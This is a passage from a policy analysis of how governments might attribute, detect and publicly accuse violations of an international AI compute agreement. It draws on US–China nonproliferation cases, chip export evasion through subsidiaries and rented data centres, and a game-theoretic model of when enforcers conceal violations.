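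The sanctions law required willfulness, a test that was easier on China than the general law of state responsibility might have been. If the seller was an organ of the Chinese state, or was exercising governmental authority in making the sale, Article 7 would have attributed the sale to China whatever its leaders knew. Lawyers could dispute whether the company met either condition, but Washington did not need to settle the point under the sanctions law.

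Critics thought this set a bad example. A speaker at a House hearing that June, recorded in Iran Watch's *House International Relations Committee Hearing*, said that Chinese officials had known about the transfer and that "silence is consent". Congress responded to the decision that September by adding a reference to "persons" to the Export-Import Bank Act. Another critic, Gary Milhollin, described a more general way to avoid sanctions in testimony reproduced in Iran Watch's *Hearing on China's Role in the Spread of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. He said that the executive branch had completed studies of other Chinese exports containing the legal and factual analysis needed for sanctions, but that the State Department left the process unfinished because finishing it would have forced sanctions and an end to its policy of engagement. If Milhollin was right, a law meant to compel punishment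 gave officials a reason not to reach a finding.

The deal may nevertheless have improved China's behaviour. The Nautilus Institute's *Einhorn on PRC Nonproliferation* records testimony by Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, that Washington knew of no transfers of equipment or material to Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear programme since the pledge. The Arms Control Association reported in early 1998 that there was no evidence of a violation. China also issued nuclear export controls in September 1997 and joined an international committee on nuclear trade the following month.

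Other evidence is less reassuring. In October 1996 the *Washington Times* reported on a CIA document about another sale to unsafeguarded Pakistani facilities, in which the company that had supplied the magnets allegedly sold a special industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment. The CIA reportedly judged that the sale had probably needed senior-level approval and that Chinese officials planned to submit false paperwork about its destination. The State Department said it had not concluded that China had broken its May promise, and did not say publicly whether the transfer came before or after the promise. An intelligence report to Congress in June 1997 called China the "principal supplier" to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996. Einhorn and his colleagues had negotiated the pledge and had reason to want it to succeed, so their assurances are not conclusive.

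### Subsidiaries, foreign data centres and intermediaries

The magnets went from one state-owned company to one laboratory, but AI work can involve many more companies. A developer may have a subsidiary abroad that rents computing power from a local operator, which bought its servers from a reseller in a third country. Each company may know only its own customer, and each government may truthfully say that it saw nothing illegal.

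The American company Aivres is a subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. In 2023 Washington put Inspur on its Entity List, a register of restricted foreign organisations, but did not list Aivres. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation, which found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion in technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was in computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, ultimately used the servers. Pao describes these exports as the use of a loophole, which is different from smuggling. Under an AI agreement, however, the parties would have to decide whether China, the United States or the host country should have known what the servers were computing.

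The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from renting overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports both estimates and notes that the two routes are now under scrutiny, following new US export rules in November 2026.

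Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because much of the trade leaves no direct record. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the amount smuggled to China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. This estimate need not contradict the 7% forecast, which is for a date two years later and counts advanced compute, including capacity rented abroad. Customs data reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* are one indirect sign of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

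Smuggling chips violates US export controls, but it is not in itself covert AI work. China has not promised the United States not to buy such chips, and a smuggled chip may only run ordinary commercial software, such as a shopping assistant. These figures matter because they indicate how much computing power is hidden from at least one government that would be held responsible for it. Much of the rented share is also outside China's territory, so Beijing could say that another government was responsible for supervising it.

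The US investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, shows how long it can take to establish even what a company did. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a major buyer of Nvidia chips, in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into foreign companies suspected of diverting chips to China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays reporting by CNN, reports no finding that Megaspeed diverted chips or that the Chinese government was involved.

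The same account describes a dispute inside the US government over whether to act before there was a finding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over his department's reluctance to designate Megaspeed as a potential national security threat. Although Megaspeed is in Singapore, President Donald Trump defended the delay by saying that acting earlier could have led to "a blow-up with China". Officials may also have hesitated because their evidence was weak.

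Attribution becomes harder still when a developer splits a run among several companies to keep each part below the limit. Article 15 of the 2001 articles allows for a breach made up of several acts, but only if the obligation defines them as wrongful in aggregate. The accuser would also have to attribute enough of the companies' acts to the state to make up the breach. If a state-owned firm carried out one stage on government orders and private firms did the rest on their own initiative, the part attributable to the state might be too small to amount to a breach.

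### Penalising the company and sparing the government

Private firms can also make accusations easier. A government can name a company, cut off its chips and seize its assets without calling a foreign leader a liar. The partner can then express shock, shut down the project and stay in the agreement.

Suppose a government gains 5 from penalising a company if the charge is right, loses 2 if it is wrong, and loses another 1 either way. It should then penalise the company if it is more than (2 + 1) / (5 + 2), or about 43%, sure of the charge. The government in the earlier example is 90% sure about the company but only 36% sure about the state, so it should act against the company and leave the state alone. If it could accuse only the state, it would not act.

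The United States has often taken this course. Kan found that by January 2006 the George W. Bush administration had imposed proliferation sanctions 15 times on Chinese "entities" and not on the government. The Clinton administration had gone further in November 2000, after China promised not to help other countries develop nuclear-capable missiles. It waived sanctions on China for past transfers but said it would penalise the Pakistani and Iranian organisations that had received the help, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*.

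Whether such penalties restore compliance depends largely on who was behind the violation. If the company acted alone, the penalty falls on the people who made the decision, and their government has reason to help. Some of China's exports to Iraq may have involved companies acting alone. The US inquiry into Iraq's weapons found no evidence that the Chinese government was complicit in supplying prohibited goods. Investigators thought newly privatised state-owned companies had probably evaded the controls, and noted signs that Beijing had stepped in to stop some deals.

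If the government ordered the work, it can move the staff and chips to another company, so penalizing the first one does little to deter it. An accuser often cannot tell whether the government ordered the work or the company acted alone, and American intelligence on China was unsettled on this point. CIA director George Tenet told senators in 2002 that Chinese firms sometimes acted on their own and that the government condoned some of their activities. A January 2003 report to Congress said that contacts with Pakistani nuclear facilities could have continued "without Beijing's knowledge or permission", but the April report dropped the phrase.

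The partner's conduct afterwards is better evidence than its denial. A government deceived by a company should be willing to open the site, secure the model, hand over the company's records, prosecute those responsible and close the gap that the company used. If the partner offers only a general promise, the accuser has learned little about who gave the orders.

An accusing government can penalise a company to show that it has responded to a violation, while leaving aside whether the company's state is responsible. In May 2003 the Bush administration sanctioned NORINCO, a large Chinese defence company, for transferring missile technology to Iran. A White House official acknowledged that Bush and President Hu Jintao did not discuss those sanctions when they met on 1 June. Washington sanctioned NORINCO again in September, and Bush did not mention weapons proliferation in his public account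 of his next meeting with Hu. Einhorn, by then out of government, complained that the administration was simply imposing sanctions instead of using them to obtain better behaviour. The sanctions were still a public response, and diplomats may have pressed the matter elsewhere.

The longer record is mixed. Chomsky, in *CRS report warns Chinese entities continue to support Iran, North Korea*, summarises a more recent congressional brief. According to the brief, which cites official US sources, the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in nuclear and missile transfers, but companies and individuals based in China continue to export relevant goods. Pressure may have changed state policy without stopping the trade. That would be a partial success for nuclear exports, where each shipment adds to a programme that takes years, but a worse result for AI if one company's training run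 produced a model that others could copy.

### Making states answerable for compute

The parties to an AI agreement could avoid much of the argument about who knew what by including a clause that makes each state responsible for every covered training run on chips in its territory, and for every run that its companies carry out or pay for abroad, whether or not the government knew. The clause would cover subsidiaries and intermediaries, and would count a run split among several companies as a single run.

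In the earlier example, the accuser's confidence that the state had breached the agreement would rise from 36% to 90% without any new evidence, because proof of the company's run would now be enough to establish a breach. A government that had been deceived would be in breach, just like one that had ordered the run.

International law permits such a clause. The Commission's commentary describes its rules as mostly residual, so states can agree on different ones. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already makes states responsible for national activities in space, including those of non-governmental entities. Article 22 of the Energy Charter Treaty, an agreement on energy trade and investment, is a narrower precedent. According to the *Commentary on the Energy Charter Treaty*, the article lets governments keep state-owned companies but prevents them from using those companies to get around the treaty.

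When companies rent compute abroad, several states would often be responsible for the same training run. If a Chinese company trained a model in Malaysia, both countries would be responsible, provided both had joined the agreement. The Commission accepts in its commentary that the same conduct may be attributable to more than one state. Shared responsibility would give host countries a reason to find out who their data centres' customers are, but it could also discourage them from joining. If Malaysia stayed out, China would still be responsible for the company's conduct, but inspectors might have no right to enter the data centre.

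The clause could also make accusation harder. Every company's breach would become its government's breach, so an accuser could no longer let its partner say that the company had acted alone. A government willing to penalise a partner's company might say nothing if it had to accuse the partner itself. The drafters could reduce this risk by separating responsibility from blame. Any breach would oblige the state to stop the run, secure the model and admit inspectors within days. Heavier penalties would follow only if the government had ordered or tolerated the run, or had failed to fix the same weakness after an earlier breach.

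A government that found an illicit run by one of its own companies would also need a reason to report it. The agreement could waive or reduce the penalties for a state that reported the run and shut it down. Otherwise, even a government that had not known about the run would have a motive to conceal it once it found out.

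## Commercial ties with the suspected violator

A government may be sure that its partner broke an agreement and still hesitate to say so because an accusation could hurt its own economy. Trade with the suspect raises *K*, the cost of accusing. The United States and the Soviet Union traded little with each other, so their treaty history is a poor guide to this pressure. American dealings with China since the 1990s are a better guide, although they mostly concern voluntary guidelines, espionage and trade policy rather than treaty violations.

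### How trade discourages an accusation

The most direct risk of confronting a suspected violator is retaliation. Manufacturers need gallium, germanium and antimony for products ranging from chips to military equipment, and China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times. In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of these minerals to the United States in response to tighter American chip controls. Its export controls in the 2025 trade war helped push Washington to back down. A government with a large market has other options, such as delaying aircraft orders.

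A suspected violator can retaliate without admitting it. China suspended the mineral ban in November 2025, but only for a year, so it could have punished the United States in November 2026 by letting the suspension expire. An accuser that lost its supplies this way would struggle to show that the accusation was the reason.

The accuser's companies may also press it to stay quiet. A firm that sells to the suspect knows roughly what a dispute would cost it, while the benefits of enforcing an agreement are spread across the country. Sometimes the government has a direct financial stake as well. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* reports that in December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in exchange for 25% of the sales. Under those terms, a dispute that stopped $1 billion of sales would cost the US government $250 million.

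Finally, the accuser may depend on the partner's technology. Many American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a report in which the Republican chairs of two congressional committees name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

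Unlike a factory that needs a constant supply of gallium, a company that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it after a dispute, and China could withhold only later versions. Enforcing the agreement at home could hurt the accuser more than losing those versions. Suppose an AI agreement required its parties to stop using any model that came from a forbidden training run. If a Chinese developer secretly trained such a model and then released it openly, American companies might build products on it before Washington learned how the developer had made it. Washington would then have to disrupt its own companies to enforce the agreement, so it might prefer not to investigate the model's origin.

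China has similar reasons to hesitate before accusing the United States, because its developers use American chips and rent computing power in foreign data centres.

### The M-11 missiles

The US government's handling of reported Chinese missile sales to Pakistan in the 1990s is an unusually well-documented example of commercial interests affecting a finding about a violation. The missile, the M-11, can carry a 500 kg warhead about 300 km. Exporting it went against the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary guidelines dating from 1987. China was not a member but promised several times to follow the guidelines. As the Congressional Research Service pointed out in 1996, the exports broke Chinese promises and American law but no international treaty.

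Under American law, transferring missile components or technology was a Category II offence, with sanctions limited to missile-related goods. Transferring complete missiles was a Category I offence and brought much heavier sanctions. Gary Milhollin, the critic of China policy who also testified about the ring magnets, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 1998 that a Category I finding would have stopped the Chinese companies responsible from launching American satellites. His testimony is in the hearing record, *Chinese Missile Proliferation* (1998).

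Washington imposed Category II sanctions in June 1991 and lifted them in March 1992, after China promised to follow the guidelines. Eight months later, according to Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, China delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan. Oehler told the senators that most American intelligence agencies accepted this almost at once, and that the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed within the next year or two. The evidence included intercepted communications, informants' reports and satellite photographs of crates at Pakistan's Sargodha air base. No photograph showed a missile outside its crate, and both China and Pakistan denied the transfer.

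In August 1993 the Clinton administration announced that China had sent Pakistan M-11 equipment, but not missiles. It imposed Category II sanctions on 11 Chinese organisations, including China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which sold commercial satellite launches.

Even these lighter sanctions threatened American satellite makers. The United States did not have enough rockets to launch all their satellites, as both witnesses at the 1998 hearing agreed. Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied hard for an exemption, and the Commerce Department supported them. The National Security Council reviewed the decision. That November Clinton decided that the sanctions did not cover satellites licensed by the Commerce Department, and in July 1994 he cleared an EchoStar satellite for launch in China while the sanctions were still in force. He lifted the sanctions in November 1994, after China made another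 promise.

The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology updated in 2003, reports that Presidents George H. W. Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers covering 20 satellite projects between 1989 and 1998. The waivers lifted a separate ban that Congress had imposed after the Tiananmen Square killings, so they show the size of the trade rather than leniency about missiles. One project, the sale of the Chinasat-8 satellite by the American company Loral, was worth $200 million.

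The administration still had to decide about the complete missiles. Senator Jesse Helms, the committee's Republican chairman, showed the hearing how White House staff had edited a 1995 arms-control report that the other agencies had approved. The draft expressed concern about a possible transfer of "M-11 missiles" and said officials were urgently seeking to resolve the matter. The edited text mentioned "M-11 related transfers", for which Washington had already imposed sanctions, and said officials were monitoring the situation. This fits the definition of overlooking because the White House acknowledged a problem while playing down its most serious part.

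On 9 September 1999, Kan writes, the intelligence agencies said publicly for the first time that Pakistan had M-11 missiles from China. But five days later the State Department replied that it was still undecided about Category I sanctions, because they required a "high standard of evidence".

On 21 November 2000, eight years after the reported delivery, the US government made a Category I finding. It waived the sanctions on China the same day in return for a new promise. It also resumed processing licences for American companies to launch satellites on Chinese rockets, which it had suspended that February, according to the Arms Control Association.

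### Did the satellite trade delay the finding?

Helms believed the administration was protecting the satellite companies, but he was a political opponent and had chosen the witnesses. Oehler gave a broader explanation, saying that Category I sanctions would have badly damaged relations with China and that officials wanted to keep their freedom to negotiate. He said that calling the intelligence inadequate was "one of the easier outs", and he doubted the evidence would ever be good enough unless Pakistan did something like parading the missiles in Karachi.

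The administration partly confirmed this account when it announced the finding. State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said that sanctions had serious "national security, foreign policy, and economic consequences", so officials had insisted on a high standard of evidence, which had contributed to the delay (*China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 2000). The accusation threshold predicts such a high standard when *K* is large. If Oehler was right that hardly any amount of evidence would have been enough, officials were treating *K* as nearly equal to *G*, the gain from a correct accusation.

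Commerce was not the only concern. Boucher listed economic consequences last, and Senator Joe Biden told the hearing that successive administrations had also wanted China's help with Korea, Cambodia, India and Pakistan. Some critics suspected corruption because Loral's chairman was a major donor to the Democratic Party, but a Justice Department task force reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced Clinton's decision on Chinasat-8.

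How much harm the delay did is also unclear. Oehler said that China had not transferred complete missiles of this class to any country since late 1992. Chinese suppliers had switched to components and production technology, which are easier to hide, and he thought this was arguably a more serious breach of the guidelines.

The law does not fully explain the delay either, because it allowed the president to waive sanctions. The administration could have announced the finding years earlier and waived the sanctions immediately. But Clinton would then have had to defend letting China off, and would have had less to offer in later negotiations. Domestic politics may finally have forced a decision. Kan cites a press report that Helms agreed in 1999 to let the Senate confirm Robert Einhorn, the official who had helped negotiate the ring-magnet pledge, in exchange for a decision on the M-11s.

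### Clinton's remark about "fudging"

Helms opened the hearing by quoting Clinton's statement that automatic sanctions put "enormous pressure on whoever is in the executive branch to fudge an evaluation". He took this remark as an admission about China.

According to the New York Times' *In Private Talk, Clinton Criticizes Laws Imposing Sanctions on Other Nations* (1998), Clinton made the remark on 27 April to about 60 evangelical Christian leaders at the White House, whom he was asking to stop supporting a bill against religious persecution. He did not say that his administration had fudged any facts, and he did not mention the M-11s in the remarks the newspaper quoted. He also had a reason to exaggerate the problem, since he wanted Congress to leave him more discretion.

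Even so, the remark fits the M-11 case well, and it matches Milhollin's complaint that officials left sanctions studies unfinished to avoid imposing penalties. The newspaper gave the example of Mexico, America's second-largest trading partner. Earlier that year, the administration had certified that Mexico was fully cooperating against drugs, despite contrary evidence that could have required sanctions.

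Clinton acted on this view in June 1998, when he vetoed another sanctions bill. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Vetoes Sanctions Bill; Sets, Imposes New Sanctions on Russia* reports that he objected because the bill required too little evidence and would apply penalties automatically. Both chambers had passed it by margins large enough to override a veto. Congress had reason for its distrust, because a president with more discretion over sanctions can also decide not to impose them.

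### The 2025 trade truce

More recent evidence comes from the truce that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached in South Korea on 30 October 2025. Washington agreed not to impose a 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and Beijing agreed to postpone a licensing system for exports of rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics.

Washington also delayed its "50% rule" for a year, according to Bloomberg's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China's Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025). The rule would have extended trade restrictions on listed companies to affiliates in which they owned at least half. It was meant to close gaps like the one between Inspur and Aivres, where a restricted parent has an unrestricted subsidiary. In exchange for access to minerals, Washington gave up a way to make evasion harder, though it did not ignore any particular violation.

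In December the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against telecommunications companies in the United States and elsewhere. Washington reportedly did so to protect the trade truce. Kaur notes in *US halted plans to sanction Chinese spy agency to maintain trade truce* that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. The *Financial Times* also reported that the administration would not introduce major new export controls on China. A US official told Axios that the administration was pursuing trade without compromising national security.

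Washington had already publicly linked the hackers to China, so it was reportedly withholding a penalty rather than the basic accusation. But sanctioning the ministry would also have made a more serious accusation, by formally holding part of the Chinese government responsible. Matt Pearl, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Axios that Washington could still respond with indictments, visa restrictions and cyber operations, and that earlier administrations had often softened their criticism of China during economic talks.

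In early 2026, before a planned April summit, Reuters reported in The Standard that the administration had shelved several technology measures, including a ban on China Telecom's American operations, restrictions on Chinese equipment for US data centres, and a ban on domestic sales of TP-Link routers. TP-Link says it is an independent American company and denies being a security risk.

These measures were precautions against what Chinese companies might do, so shelving them did not necessarily mean overlooking past conduct. The truce also does not explain the whole delay. Two of Reuters' sources said that a senior Commerce Department official had been slow to advance the measures for much of 2025, citing the need for higher-level approval.

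The article also reports, from the same number of sources, that after the truce leaders told staff in the office that polices foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". This may matter more for an AI agreement, because it means commercial pressure can take effect before officials have anything to accuse a partner of. Officials who stop looking for violations will find fewer, so they will seldom have to decide whether to speak up about one.

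None of these decisions concerned a treaty violation, and much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials. The decisions do show a government postponing penalties and precautions to protect a trade deal, and Trump openly defended the delay over Megaspeed for that reason. None of this evidence shows the government denying a violation it knew about.

### The chip rules of November 2026

Washington did not always put the truce first. In November 2026 it tightened its rules on exporting AI chips in the same week Trump was due to visit China, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Trump's officials disagreed about chip exports and were preparing for a Chinese response. The Straits Times reports that the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections had strengthened calls for a tougher line. Domestic politics can evidently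 outweigh the fear of retaliation.

Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that week. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules violated understandings between the two leaders, a reference to the truce, and warned of unspecified countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban, which was due to expire three days later. Soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing 737s, the largest Boeing order from a Chinese airline since 2017.

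Beijing accused Washington in public but held back the penalty. The dispute was about trade rather than arms control, but it is the closest recent parallel to accusing a treaty partner, because one side said the other had broken a bargain between them. Commercial ties did not prevent the accusation, though they may have helped delay any punishment.

Beijing had other reasons for restraint. Xi wanted stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and the effect of the chip rules would depend on how strictly Washington enforced them. Beijing also gave up little by extending the suspension, because it now expires on 10 January, along with other parts of the truce. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch".

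### When trade gives the accuser leverage

Trade also gives the accuser something it can threaten to withdraw. Milhollin argued that a Chinese company would not sell Pakistan a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of equipment if it expected to lose satellite contracts worth many millions. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials had made a similar case for allowing the launches, which they described as a key incentive for China to control its missile exports. In 1998 the Clinton administration reportedly offered China more launches and a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions in return for further cooperation on missiles.

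Trade can raise *G* as well as *K*, because a partner that fears losing business is more likely to stop cheating. With *G* at 10, *F* (the harm from a false accusation) at 6 and *K* at 4, the accusation threshold is 62.5%. If trade adds 3 to *K* and nothing to *G*, the threshold rises to about 81%. If it adds 3 to *K* and 5 to *G*, the threshold is about 62%, slightly lower than without trade.

More generally, if *t* is the threshold without trade, then trade makes an accusation easier to justify only when

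increase in *K* < *t* × (increase in *G*).

The accuser loses *K* whether or not the charge is correct but receives *G* only if it is, so any increase in *K* has to be offset by a larger increase in *G*. In this example, *G* has to rise by more than 4.8 to offset an increase of 3 in *K*.

The increase in *G* depends on whether the partner believes the accuser will accept losses too. Clinton's exemption for satellites weakened that belief, since it spared the Chinese companies the loss they cared about most. The George W. Bush administration was more willing to accept losses. In September 2001 it imposed sanctions over Chinese missile exports to Pakistan that effectively blocked satellite exports to China, and in 2003 it extended the block with new sanctions on NORINCO.

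The results were mixed. China published its missile export controls in August 2002, 21 months after promising to do so "as soon as possible". The sanctions may have helped, but the controls also appeared shortly before a summit between Bush and Jiang Zemin, then China's president. An intelligence report covering 2010 found that Chinese organisations were still supplying missile-related items to Pakistan.

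Leverage is also weaker when the partner can buy elsewhere. At the 1998 hearing, Senator Dianne Feinstein asked what Washington would gain by refusing to sell China a satellite if a German company then supplied one. Milhollin replied that an effective policy sometimes meant accepting such losses. The most advanced AI chips are harder to replace, which gives Washington considerable leverage over Chinese developers. But China has similar leverage through minerals, so each government's ability to retaliate could cancel out much of the other's leverage.

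### Companies that would gain from an accusation

Some companies want their government to speak up about violations. An AI developer that obeys the limits in an agreement falls behind a foreign rival that secretly ignores them, so it has a reason to report suspicious hiring, unexplained advances or unusual orders for equipment. It may also hope that its government will bar the rival's products. Chipmakers with customers in the suspect's country, and companies that have built products on the suspect's models, would have a reason to want their government to stay quiet.

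The first group might not prevail. The Congressional Research Service noted that if sanctions had blocked Chinese launches in 1993, other American companies and Russian and European launch providers might have benefited. Yet most of the visible pressure to punish China came from Congress, while Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied against the sanctions. A company that could lose an existing contract usually has more reason to act than one that might win new business.

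AI developers could be more active in reporting violations than launch companies were, because a rival's secret model might threaten their whole business. Their reports would also be less reliable for that reason, since a developer can gain from a false charge that keeps a competitor out of the market. Governments would have to check such reports carefully. A company might also stay silent to protect its own sales in the partner's country.

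### Penalties kept apart from trade

An agreement could reduce *K* by starting with small penalties unrelated to trade, so that the government raising the complaint would not have to begin by putting its own exporters at risk. Daley's proposal for graduated consequences includes closer inspection, which fits this approach, but also the suspension of reciprocal market access, which is a trade penalty. Other penalties could also be limited to AI, such as a temporary cap on the size of declared training runs or a requirement to pause the suspect cluster until inspectors had answers.

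Suppose such a system reduces *K* from 4 to 1. A false charge would do less damage if it led mainly to an extra inspection, so *F* might fall from 6 to 3. The gain, *G*, would probably shrink too, because a partner has less reason to fear a small penalty. If *G* fell from 10 to 6, the threshold would drop from 62.5% to about 44%. But if the partner could ignore the penalty and *G* fell to 2, the threshold would rise to 80%. The first penalties therefore have to be small enough for an accuser to use but too large for the partner to ignore, especially when a covert training run may finish within months.

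The M-11 case suggests making only the small penalties automatic. Officials have little reason to fudge a finding that leads only to an inspection. For heavier penalties, the agreement could require each government to state what it had found, then let it decide separately whether to punish the partner. The agreement could also set a deadline for the finding, so that a government could not hold it back for eight years to use in bargaining.

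The parties could promise not to impose tariffs or export bans on a country that raised a concern in good faith, but it would be harder to keep the dispute separate from trade in practice. A partner could still delay an aircraft order or let a mineral suspension expire, and give another reason. China's response in November 2026 shows that a government can keep the two matters separate when it wants to. An accuser would still have to predict whether its partner would do so, and it could reduce the damage from a wrong guess by finding other suppliers before a dispute began.

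## Fear that an accusation would start a race

A government that publicly accuses a partner of breaking the agreement may face retaliation from that partner. It also alerts other governments to the violation, and some of them may respond by breaking the agreement themselves (a reactive violation). A government that wants the agreement to survive may therefore say nothing, even if it has no trade to lose.

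Most scholars of international institutions expect exposure to discourage violations, because it can shame or punish the violator and reassures everyone else that they will hear about cheating. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson (2018) agree that this is often right and explain when it is wrong.

### The enforcer, the violator and the onlooker

Their theory takes the form of a game with three players. The enforcer is a well-informed state that wants others to follow the rules. The violator may break them. The onlooker is another state that would rather comply, but might change its mind if it knew what the violator had done. The game runs as follows:

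1. Chance sets how much the violator would gain from breaking the rules, either a lot or a little.
2. The violator decides whether to break them. The enforcer sees the decision and the onlooker does not.
3. If there is a violation, chance sets how severely the enforcer can punish it.
4. The enforcer reveals the violation or hides it.
5. After a revelation, the violator either returns to compliance and escapes punishment, or carries on and takes the punishment.
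6. The onlooker decides whether to break the rules too.

All three players want as many states as possible to comply. The violator and the onlooker also value the forbidden capability, and each values it more if the other has it, because it could use the capability to defend itself. Other things being equal, the enforcer slightly prefers not to hide a violation. It always knows whether a violation has occurred and cannot make a false accusation, so the game covers only the consequences of true ones.

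Carnegie and Carson prove that, under certain assumptions about the payoffs, the enforcer hides a violation when exposing it would not stop the violator and the onlooker would comply only if it didn't know about the violation. Otherwise, the enforcer discloses it.

For example, suppose the onlooker gains 5 for every state that complies, including itself. The forbidden capability is worth 2 to the onlooker, or 8 if the violator has it too. If the violator complies, the onlooker gets 10 by complying and 7 by cheating, so it complies. If the onlooker learns that the violator has cheated and will not stop, it gets 5 by complying and 8 by cheating, so it cheats.

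Now suppose the enforcer gains 10 for every state that complies and loses 1 by hiding a violation. Its payoffs are then:

| | Violator would stop if exposed | Violator would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Onlooker would not react | Reveal: 20. Hide: 9 | Reveal: 10. Hide: 9 |
| Onlooker would react | Reveal: 20. Hide: 9 | Reveal: 0. Hide: 9 |

Hiding is better only in the bottom-right cell, where revealing one violation produces two.

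Concealment also depends on how the onlooker interprets silence. With these numbers, the onlooker complies as long as it thinks the chance of a hidden violation is below 50%. Suppose the violator has a 30% chance of being tempted to cheat, and the enforcer is too weak to stop it in half of those cases. In 100 such situations, 70 would involve no violation, the enforcer would expose and reverse a violation in 15, and it would hide one in the other 15. Silence would then conceal a violation in 15 cases out of 85, or about 18%, and the onlooker would comply. If the violator were tempted 70% of the time and the enforcer were too weak in 80% of those cases, silence would conceal a violation 65% of the time. The onlooker would then cheat even if the enforcer stayed silent, so the enforcer would gain nothing by hiding the violation. An enforcer could try to avoid this suspicion by promising to reveal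 every violation, but others would have little reason to believe the promise, because the enforcer would be tempted to stay silent whenever it found a violation it could not reverse.

Carnegie and Carson give two reasons why an onlooker might react to learning of a violation. In the *threat mechanism*, the violator's new capability endangers the onlooker, which acquires the same capability in self-defence. In the *pessimism mechanism*, the onlooker learns that cheating is more common than it thought and concludes that its own reputation would suffer less if it cheated. This can happen even if the violator is no danger to it. The pessimism mechanism comes partly from sociology and economics. Studies of tax compliance, for example, have found that people underestimate violations they cannot easily see and follow the rules more closely as a result.

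The mathematics supports only the threat mechanism. Each state's compliance adds the same amount to the onlooker's payoff however many others comply, so expecting fewer of them to comply does not make complying less attractive. If the 6 in the example were 0, the onlooker would comply whatever the violator did. The only support for the pessimism mechanism is therefore the historical evidence.

### Thirteen nuclear programmes

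Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on how the United States handled other countries' secret nuclear weapons programmes. They included states that had not yet openly tested or announced a weapon and that secretly pursued a military nuclear capability after the norm against proliferation took shape in the late 1960s. They left out Iran because the case was still open, Yugoslavia because key American documents remain classified, and Syria because Washington had no better information than other governments.

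The researchers used internal American assessments of each programme to judge whether officials expected the country to give way under pressure. They rated the risk of reactive violations by how many other states officials expected to respond and by the age of the non-proliferation regime, which they treated as most fragile between 1968 and 1978. They counted official statements, authorised leaks and private briefings to other governments as publicity.

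| | Officials expected compliance | Officials did not expect compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk of reactive violations | Algeria, Libya | Argentina, Brazil |
| High risk of reactive violations | Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

Washington at some point hid the five programmes that fall in the bottom-right cell and publicised the other eight, as the theory predicts. This fit across all 13 cases calls for some caution, because Carnegie and Carson coded both the conditions and the outcomes, and the officials whose assessments they relied on were often arguing for a policy. An official who wanted to avoid a confrontation had a reason to write that pressure would fail.

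### Israel in 1969

In November 1968 the United States was negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel, which had promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. Paul Warnke, the American negotiator, thought this ruled out possessing the components of a bomb. Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin replied that, in his personal view, a country introduced a weapon by testing or publicly acknowledging it. Burr and Cohen (2014), who edited the declassified papers, report that President Johnson told Warnke to back off. The two governments completed the deal without agreeing on what "introduce" meant.

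By early 1969 Warnke believed that Israel had a bomb or was very close to one. He urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to put heavy pressure on Israel, and Laird and his deputy, David Packard, were receptive. In April Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a secret study. The State and Defense Departments agreed that Israel should halt its programme and sign the NPT, but Defense wanted to press harder and sooner. On 14 July Packard warned that failing to press Israel would involve the United States "in a conspiracy with Israel".

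Kissinger weighed the alternative that month in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969). He reasoned that Washington would prefer Israel not to have the bomb, but might be unable to prevent it and might not want to try. It could still persuade Israel to keep the bomb secret, and the international consequences would begin only when the public knew. He also listed objections. Delivering the jets in return for silence would create "an indefensible record" for a government that said it opposed proliferation, and Israel could still reveal the bomb indirectly without breaking its promise. Burr and Cohen found no evidence of whether Nixon saw this version.

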